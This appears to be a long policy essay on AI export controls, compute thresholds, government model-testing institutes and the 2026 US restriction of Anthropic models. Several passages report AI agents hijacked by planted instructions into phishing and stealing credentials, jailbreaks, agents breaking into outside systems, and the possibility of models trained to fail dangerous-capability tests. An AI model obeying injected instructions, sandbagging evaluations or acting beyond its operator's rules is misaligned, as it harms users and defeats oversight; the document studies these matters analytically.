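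That fits their argument, but it doesn't show that the missing definition caused the reversal. A new president wanted a different trade policy, and he could have withdrawn a precise rule about nerve agents too. Rules based on capability have also changed at convenient moments. According to the Cravath lawyers, companies' objections shortened the government's early access to models under Executive Order 14409, which has a secret cyber threshold. Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold shortly before its verdict on Mythos 5. A clear definition would make such changes easier to criticise but wouldn't prevent them.

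The department didn't formally rescind the diffusion rule until 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the replacement also removed the licence requirement for model weights above 10²⁶ operations. (When the government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, it had named the model instead of counting operations.)

### The H200 sales

Gupta and Reddie's best example is the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to government-approved Chinese buyers. The United States would receive a 25% share, according to his post, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming it would deny them.

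In *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, Goel reports figures that a House committee released in November. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips to China between December and May, and the department approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Of those, 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military. The records don't show how many chips arrived, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

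A rough calculation puts the licences beside the old limit. The department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent. If they were all H200s, which Nvidia rates at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training used 40% of that speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (150,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or about 19 days.

The largest Chinese models had been trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. One customer's approved chips could train a model with five times as much compute, or about 10²⁶ operations, in under three weeks. Either 10²⁶ no longer marked the start of serious danger, in which case officials should have been able to explain what had changed, or the government was allowing a good deal of risk.

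There may have been a security reason for the H200 sales. In 2025 the administration opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back On Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reports the administration's argument that extra burdens would push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, particularly in China. The same reasoning could justify the H200 sales, because a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia gives less money to Nvidia's Chinese rivals. The department also says it added national security requirements for applicants.

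The payment is much harder to explain as a security measure. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which relays newspaper reports, the chips had to pass through the United States for security checks and a 25% tariff. The checks could reduce smuggling, but the tariff doesn't change what an H200 can compute once it reaches China. An assessment of what Chinese developers could do with the chips, dated before Trump's announcement, would be the best evidence that a judgement about danger came first.

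### Dangerous systems below the limit

Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute limits miss many systems that matter in war. Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such software could help sink a ship, and training it would take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

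These cases show that a model trained with little computing power can be dangerous, but not that large models are harmless. Executive Order 14110 was also mostly about other dangers, such as help with pathogens. Gupta and Reddie want the government to replace fixed limits with regular tests of whether systems can carry out specific dangerous tasks. Such tests would reveal a dangerous small model only if its developer submitted it, and a foreign navy would not submit its targeting software to the US government.

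Their other example is DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model trained on chips that complied with US export rules. Better algorithms partly made up for weaker hardware. But Chinese companies still have less computing power than American ones, as ChinaTalk notes, so the controls may have slowed them without stopping them. Measuring the effect would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips.

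### The case for counting

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a filter. A regulator would use it to find models that deserve a closer look, then test what those models can do before deciding on restrictions. European law already takes this approach to websites by requiring a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess its risks, even without evidence that it has harmed anyone.

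Compute has several practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm roughly how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. It is also hard to fake. A developer might train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, but cutting the training compute will usually produce a weaker model.

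Limits on a chip's specifications are easier to get around than a limit on training operations. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia designed the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links between chips, and sold it in China until the Commerce Department tightened the rule a year later. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore applies less well to chip limits.

Another advantage of a computing limit is that reaching it is expensive, so it tends not to cover small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and that the EU's limit of 10²⁵ cost a tenth of that. Gupta and Reddie make nearly the opposite argument, that large firms can absorb the cost of complying while small laboratories often cannot. Both can be right at different times. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite for AI chips,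 the $70 million run will cost about $9 million after 6.3 years, and a fixed limit would cover many more developers. Gupta and Reddie have a stronger case against the diffusion rule's quotas, which limited poorer countries' access to computing power without any evidence that they had misused AI.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8, and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51 (0.8³), and differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the differences in risk (0.51² ≈ 0.26). A proxy this weak may be enough to decide which models to test first, but it is a poor basis for banning one.

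They recommended counting only the main training run and leaving out later refinement, which at the time usually added about 1% to the total computing power. They knew that refinement could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which usually counts as refinement, on hold for safety reasons. The recommended method could therefore now leave out work that a leading developer considers risky enough to delay.

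The two pairs of researchers agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Gupta and Reddie write that they "do not claim that compute is irrelevant". They would keep compute limits but update them based on test results, and Heim and Koessler also want limits that change as the technology does. Both pairs think evidence about capability should decide which safeguards a model needs. They disagree mostly about governments. Heim and Koessler describe how a filter should work, while Gupta and Reddie describe how the US government has used one.

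The closer test that Heim and Koessler recommend is often impossible for chip exports because the model to be tested hasn't been trained yet. A licensing officer can ask who will use 10,000 chips and for what, but then has to guess at the danger from the number of chips and the identity of the buyer.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 relies on those two facts. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other places, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's published figures, about 760 H200 chips would reach the limit. The buyer's nationality is a rough substitute for the intent that Gupta and Reddie want to measure.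 A Chinese hospital chain that rented enough computing power to analyse scans would trigger the licence requirement, just as a weapons laboratory would.

### The government as a seller

The US government also earns money and influence from the exports it controls. If every approved chip had sold for an assumed $30,000, the 25% payment would have come to about $6.6 billion. That is little more than a thousandth of annual federal revenue, so it seems unlikely to have driven the policy alone. Sales for American companies and better relations with Beijing were probably worth more to the administration. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been reluctant to anger Beijing during trade negotiations.

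Lutnick's department both licenses and promotes exports. On 16 November 2026, it announced the stricter rule on remote access and chose 33 groups of companies to sell American AI abroad, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report. The groups have 19 lead companies in total, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The groups don't receive contracts, but the department's International Trade Administration says their support may include federal financing, help from US officials in winning customers, and faster review of export licences.

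The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the administration would name more than two dozen "national champions" in AI, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan aims to help American companies win business from Chinese rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the story (CNA, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*). A week after choosing the 33 groups, the department announced a deal to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

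A government that has named a company its champion would find it awkward to declare that company's product too dangerous to export. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) also warns against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. But a faster licence review isn't necessarily more lenient. If the department approved the 33 groups' applications much more often than other companies' similar applications for the same chips and destinations, that would suggest that promotion had affected its judgement of danger.

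The department still restricts sales that American companies would like to make. The remote-access rule limits business with data centres in several countries, including Malaysia and Thailand. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence source. But the National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may explain its timing better than its content.

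Gupta and Reddie's remedy would not remove this conflict. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, to run tests that are independent of AI companies, but the centre is also part of the Commerce Department.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its export-control catalogue. ChinaTalk counts 14 bans and 26 licence requirements. The ministry took comments for a month, but companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately.

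For the most advanced AI models, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods if the model met any one of three tests:

- The developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It has "global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The ministry said it had consulted international practice, and its figure for operations matches the American one. No Chinese model was known to have reached that figure by 20 October, but four had passed the limit of 2 trillion parameters, so the size limit matters more for now. Developers could avoid it by building slightly smaller models.

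None of the three tests mentions weapons or cyberattacks. A model could rank in the top ten for overall performance, worldwide use, training efficiency or even safety, so a Chinese developer might need a licence because its model was unusually safe. This makes sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China, but not as a measure of danger. American officials justified the 10²⁶ figure by the threat of weapons and cyberattacks, but it would now help protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. This supports Gupta and Reddie's claim that a compute limit can outlive its original purpose.

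The draft also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large open-weight models before the rules take effect. Beijing would hardly want to encourage that if it mainly feared misuse. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to protect trade secrets, since a licence can't make published information secret again. The American diffusion rule had also exempted published weights.

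Bargaining power is a plausible motive because China's recent additions to the catalogue mostly covered processing and manufacturing technology for rare earths, magnets and batteries, where other countries depend on Chinese suppliers. AI gives Beijing less leverage, since foreign customers can use American models or download many Chinese ones for free. Chinese state media reported in October that Beijing had allowed DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas, according to Stan. Officials may therefore care more about having the power to refuse exports than about using it now.

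The draft would also make it harder for Chinese AI companies to move abroad. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review reversed the deal. Under the new system, a company would have to register before a foreign owner took control of its technology.

Other categories in the draft are closer to conventional ideas of danger. ChinaTalk classifies the controls on cyber capabilities, training data and minority-language technology as mainly protecting state security. Most Western lists also include cyber capabilities, but controlling minority-language technology suggests a much broader idea of what threatens the state. Xi Jinping has said that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security, so Chinese officials may not separate commercial value from danger when drawing up such lists.

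The categories therefore seem to reflect both danger and commercial advantage. Commercial advantage seems to explain more of the rules for advanced models, and state security more of the rules for cyber tools. Licensing decisions will be better evidence of Beijing's motives than the draft. If Beijing refuses licences for models with strong hacking skills even when relations with Washington are good, it is probably worried about misuse. If approvals rise and fall with tariffs and American chip controls, the list is mainly a bargaining tool.

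## How do government testers decide what to look for?

Gupta and Reddie want governments to test whether AI systems can carry out specific dangerous tasks, instead of counting chips. Someone has to choose those tasks. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced models, and in 2025 ministers in both countries renamed their institute and changed its purpose.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

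Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study dangerous AI abilities, loss of human control and effects on society, including biased outputs and discrimination. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). His department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave it a narrower focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

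The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and it lost some of its topics before it was renamed. In March 2025 the magazine Wired reported that NIST had dropped any mention of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its new agreement with the institute's outside research partners, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the statement quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but then made national security the standard for the centre's own tests.

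| Topic | British announcement | US announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Added, with a new team on criminal misuse | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Not named |
| Backdoors and other hidden flaws in rivals' AI systems | Not named | Added |
| How the US compares with other countries in AI | Not applicable | Added |
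| Foreign rules that burden American companies | Not applicable | Added, as something to resist |

Kyle said that the work of AISI, the British institute, would not change, and he was mostly right. AISI has continued to study loss of control, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots. The clearest exception was bias, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that ministers had explicitly excluded it from AISI's work.

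Governments have a good practical reason to concentrate their testing on weapons and cyberattacks. Officials can see intelligence that universities can't and can handle test results too sensitive to publish, whereas any competent academic can measure bias. But the last two American additions have nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. With them, Lutnick gave the centre a commercial and diplomatic job alongside its technical one.

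The British motive is less clear. Kyle made his announcement three days after Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration at an international AI summit in Paris, so he may have wanted to please Washington. He may equally have thought that voters would rather pay for a security institute than a safety one. Internal papers from before the summit would help explain the decision, especially if they showed that officials had already proposed the change on technical grounds.

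### CAISI tests DeepSeek

Early in its work on its new tasks, CAISI evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). The evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the company's models.

| What CAISI measured | What it found | Main concern |
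|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, in which an AI agent obeys malicious instructions planted in material it reads | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as those using American models | Security |
| Jailbreaks | The DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, the American ones 8% | Security |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many | Political content |
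| Performance | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Market rivalry |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less for similar performance | Market rivalry |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January | Market rivalry |

The hijacking result is the most useful of these to a customer. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, and any company that lets an agent read its incoming email faces similar risks. The jailbreak result matters to a business that wants to offer a DeepSeek model to the public. It matters less for deliberate misuse, since someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards.

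OpenAI put Astra in its top danger category because the model was so good at hacking, yet CAISI treated DeepSeek's weaker hacking as a shortcoming. Being worse at hacking makes DeepSeek a worse product but also a smaller threat. Lutnick mentioned only the product, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

The political test came from the White House, which had told CAISI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Users could reasonably want to know whether a model repeats them, and propaganda in a widely used model might have security consequences. But the plan included no similar check on whether American models repeat the US government's misleading claims.

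*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Eric Hartford, called the evaluation a political attack. Hartford is known for making versions of open models without built-in refusals and has an obvious stake in open models. He pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of a backdoor or of models sending data to China, although readers might easily come away fearing both. CAISI hadn't claimed to find a backdoor, and its comparison included gpt-oss, which is also free to download, so the report did not simply set open models against closed ones.

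CAISI had also found two serious flaws in an American product, ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published the same month. Together the flaws could let an attacker control computers that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers looked for weaknesses in both American and Chinese products, but OpenAI announced its own flaws in a post praising the partnership, while the commerce secretary announced DeepSeek's.

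Good practice explains part of that difference. A company should have time to repair its product before outsiders learn of the flaw, but nobody can repair copies of a model that users have already downloaded. The charge of rivalry would be easier to judge if CAISI published the same six measurements for American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's, as prominently as it did for DeepSeek's. On the 2025 evidence, the security tests were sound, but the department used them to promote American companies.

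### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a classified test to CAISI's unclassified evaluations. Under the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) lead the design of the classified cyber benchmark, and the NSA director sets the threshold for a *covered frontier model*. Developers may ask whether a model they are still building meets that threshold. If it does, they may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

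The order sets a window of "up to 30 days" before the first outside partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. News reports often describe the window as 30 days before release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could comply by handing over its model the day before those partners get it.

The designers must consult Commerce, through NIST, about the scheme, but the NSA director is not required to consult it about the threshold. CAISI, the centre with the most experience of testing models in the open, therefore has no guaranteed say in which models count as dangerous.

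The threshold covers only cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collect objections from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed the order. Its researcher Theo Bearman wants the threshold to include weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. O'Brien wants it to cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which are often its most capable. The order lets developers ask about unfinished models, but it ties the access period to a release, so the period would never begin for a model that is never released.

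The order covers only cyber capabilities. It followed Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos Preview, and AISI's own tests had confirmed that the model could carry out a long simulated attack by itself. This evidence changed what officials treated as dangerous, but they were also preparing for the danger they had most recently read about. Anthropic had been classing its models as a possible biological risk since May 2025, and no comparable order followed.

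The NSA's own interests may matter too. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. In August a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). An agency might want early access to a model that is good at breaking into networks because it breaks into foreign networks itself, or because it is worried about attacks on American hospitals, so the request alone doesn't show which motive is behind it. The NSA's records of whether its staff spent the 30 days measuring the model or using it could help distinguish the two.

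### How voluntary is it?

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed it by order anyway. He would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one, and without either the courts would have stopped him.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these actions amount to licensing without a law. The Center, a progressive think tank that opposes this president, concedes that another administration might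 legitimately have restricted the same models. Its main complaint is that nobody can check the government's decisions. Officials could in theory give one political party early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico in June that approval had become an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Officials had not yet finished the framework at the time. Written rules might have addressed his criticism, but officials chose not to publish the ones they wrote.

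### What is known about the unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. On 4 August officials briefed a small group of companies. Reuters named Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to the Taiwanese news report *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用* (UDN).

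Most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from people who spoke to reporters about that meeting. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the scheme applies only to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability on benchmarks. His sources expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not be covered. They also thought that companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

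If the phrase means "close to the best available", a model can drop out of the category because a better one is released. Suppose, with invented scores, that the category covers any model within 10 points of the leader. In August the leader scores 80, so a model that scores 75 is covered. By December the leader scores 95 and the cut-off has risen to 85, so the model that scores 75 is no longer covered, although it can still break into everything it could in August. A fixed threshold would instead cover more models every month. It isn't public which kind of threshold the NSA director chose.

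Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' September article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because Altman said so. He called the review "productive".

### Why exempt open-weight models?

Open-weight models are exempt from the review, however good they are at hacking. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption separately from the Journal. The exemption looks backwards in terms of danger, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Testing such a model before release is therefore more valuable than testing one that its developer can switch off.

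Exempting open models makes a difference only for those strong enough to cross the threshold, since the threshold would already leave out weaker ones. The usual defence, that open models are weaker, therefore doesn't explain why they need an exemption. Officials may have thought of this, since Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state-agency report based on American press coverage, adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jump. Officials also don't expect open models to stay behind. In their December statement on cryptography, the NSA and two other bodies predicted that criminals and foreign adversaries would eventually use the capabilities of today's leading models, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

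Industrial policy is the explanation with the most direct support. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that such models had a "tremendous role" (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes some open models and sells chips to the people who run them, had been arguing publicly for open models.

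The rule burdens OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but exempts cheaper competitors. This does not fit the simplest version of Stigler's theory, in which market leaders use the state against challengers. The Straits Times calls the exemption a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had asked for compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. If a company captured this rule, Nvidia is the more likely candidate. Showing that would require a draft that covered open models and was written before Nvidia made its representations, and nobody has produced one.

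Competition with China could have led to the same result. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that shook investors' confidence in America's lead. An American developer competing with a free Chinese model would resent a month's delay that its rival didn't face. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit explanations based on nearly anything else that happened that summer.

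The exemption also spares Chinese open models, and Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in less than two months, so a concession to Beijing is conceivable but unlikely. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips, which the administration probably would not have done if it were planning a concession. Chinese companies also gain little from the exemption, because they would never have taken a voluntary American test.

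The difficulty of enforcement explains the exemption for Chinese developers better than diplomacy does. Washington can't make Moonshot give the NSA an unreleased model, and once Moonshot publishes the weights, American officials can download and test them without asking, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. Enforcement doesn't explain the exemption for American developers, because the government invited Nvidia and Meta to the briefing and can enforce rules against them as easily as against OpenAI.

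So the Chinese exemption is probably practical, and the American one probably reflects industrial policy. An American open model that matches the best closed models at hacking would test the American explanation. If officials ask to see it before release, the American exemption was based on capability rather than industrial policy.

### Should the threshold be secret?

The best argument for secrecy is that a test stops working once it is public. Published questions end up in training data, and scores then reflect memory as well as skill. A company that wanted to avoid review could also train its model to fail the published hacking tasks while keeping its other hacking skills. Publishing the cut-off score would make this easier, because the company would know how low the model had to score.

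A detailed cyber benchmark might also help attackers, since it would show which attacks current models can complete. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion piece, accepts that secret approval inspires little confidence and notes that nobody approves medicines that way. But it sees the framework mainly as a way to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive tools, which any government would keep to itself. If that is right, the framework was never meant to certify that a model is safe, so it can't reassure the public and officials shouldn't present it as if it could.

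Secrecy also hides mistakes. Take two companies whose models are equally good at hacking, with a true score of 68 against a threshold of 70, and suppose that test results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. (The numbers are invented.) Each model has about a 31% chance of scoring 70 or more. The chance that exactly one of them does is

2 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.43

In more than two cases out of five, the government would class one of two equally capable models as a covered frontier model but not the other. If the scores were public, the company whose model was covered could point to its rival and ask for another test. When the scores are secret, outsiders can't tell measurement error from favouritism.

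In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says it understands that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the agency has the knowledge to catch an error. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models under security clearance. These centres take money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, but not from AI developers, so they would be a better check on companies than on the agency.

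The Congressional Research Service also warns that if the government collects sensitive details of the most capable models in its own systems, it creates a target for spies and criminals. Keeping the framework from the public does not protect those details.

Secrecy can also favour big companies over small ones. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the document published. Most of those developers are exempt, so the harm to them is limited for now. A small company with a closed model has a bigger problem. It may have to decide whether to submit to rules it has never read, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed on the day of the briefing.

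The two sides are partly arguing about different documents. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. School exams work this way, with a public syllabus and secret questions. NIST already runs a similar programme, launched in July, that grades AI models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). AISI publicly described its simulated attack and reported Mythos Preview's success rate without publishing hacking instructions.

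The exact cut-off is the only item with a strong case for both publication and secrecy, because publishing it invites companies to stop just short of it and hiding it prevents any appeal. Officials could tell each developer its own score and the cut-off in confidence, which the order allows by providing for assessments to be shared with developers "as appropriate". Security justifies hiding the test questions much better than it justifies hiding which abilities they test. Once a model has been released, the case for hiding the definition, the list of abilities tested and the names of participants is weak.

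In October Conner asked whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to those models. Its published tests have been the best outside check on American companies' claims about hacking.

### A new category after the break-ins

On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the government's testing body, joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten new voluntary practices for handling accidents while companies train and test AI agents. CAISI had by then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to suit the president's order on terminology. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security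 measures. The category covers more than hacking, since making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission could count.

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. These disclosures probably influenced the guidance, but the government had taken an interest in AI incidents before them. NIST had held a workshop on managing such incidents in May, and the AI Action Plan had recommended work of this kind in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Loss of control, usually classed as a "safety" topic, had stayed on the government's agenda through two changes of name.

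Under the definition, a control incident must involve uninstructed behavior. An agent that obeys instructions planted by an attacker, as DeepSeek's did in CAISI's hijacking test, has not caused one, because the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. A model that tracks a protest movement or unfairly rejects job applicants because its operator set it up to do so has not caused one either, however much harm it does.

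## Why did the United States restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old, and its secret cyber threshold did not yet exist. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the restriction as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Officials used an *is-informed letter*, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. They withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

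### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan, and added that Jassy had stressed his concern about every leading developer's models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon gave officials a report on the jailbreak, and at least five other companies, which the article does not name, called officials that evening or the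 next morning.

Amazon stood to lose from a ban because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business. It also develops competing models, so it could have benefited from one. There is no public evidence that Amazon asked for export controls.

An official and a source at Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. The official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. The Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, by about 10 p.m.

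Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of government-approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the controls, so Mythos 5 returned first despite its weaker safeguards.

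On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that his letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The word "approve" is surprising because an executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing four weeks earlier.

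### How an is-informed letter works

US export rules mostly work from a public list, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names the products and technologies that need a licence for particular destinations. Companies check their exports against this list. BIS can bypass it by sending one company an is-informed letter, which says that certain exports now need a licence because the product might reach a dangerous user. The company must stop those exports until it has a licence.

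BIS sends such letters fairly regularly, often before broader public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the usual kind, and the table compares it with the letter Anthropic received.

| | Usual letter | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Chips or chipmaking equipment | Two AI models that customers use over the internet |
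| Who cannot receive it without a licence | Particular buyers, often in China | Every foreign national in the world, including people living in the United States |
| Stated worry | Weapons of mass destruction | Military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern |

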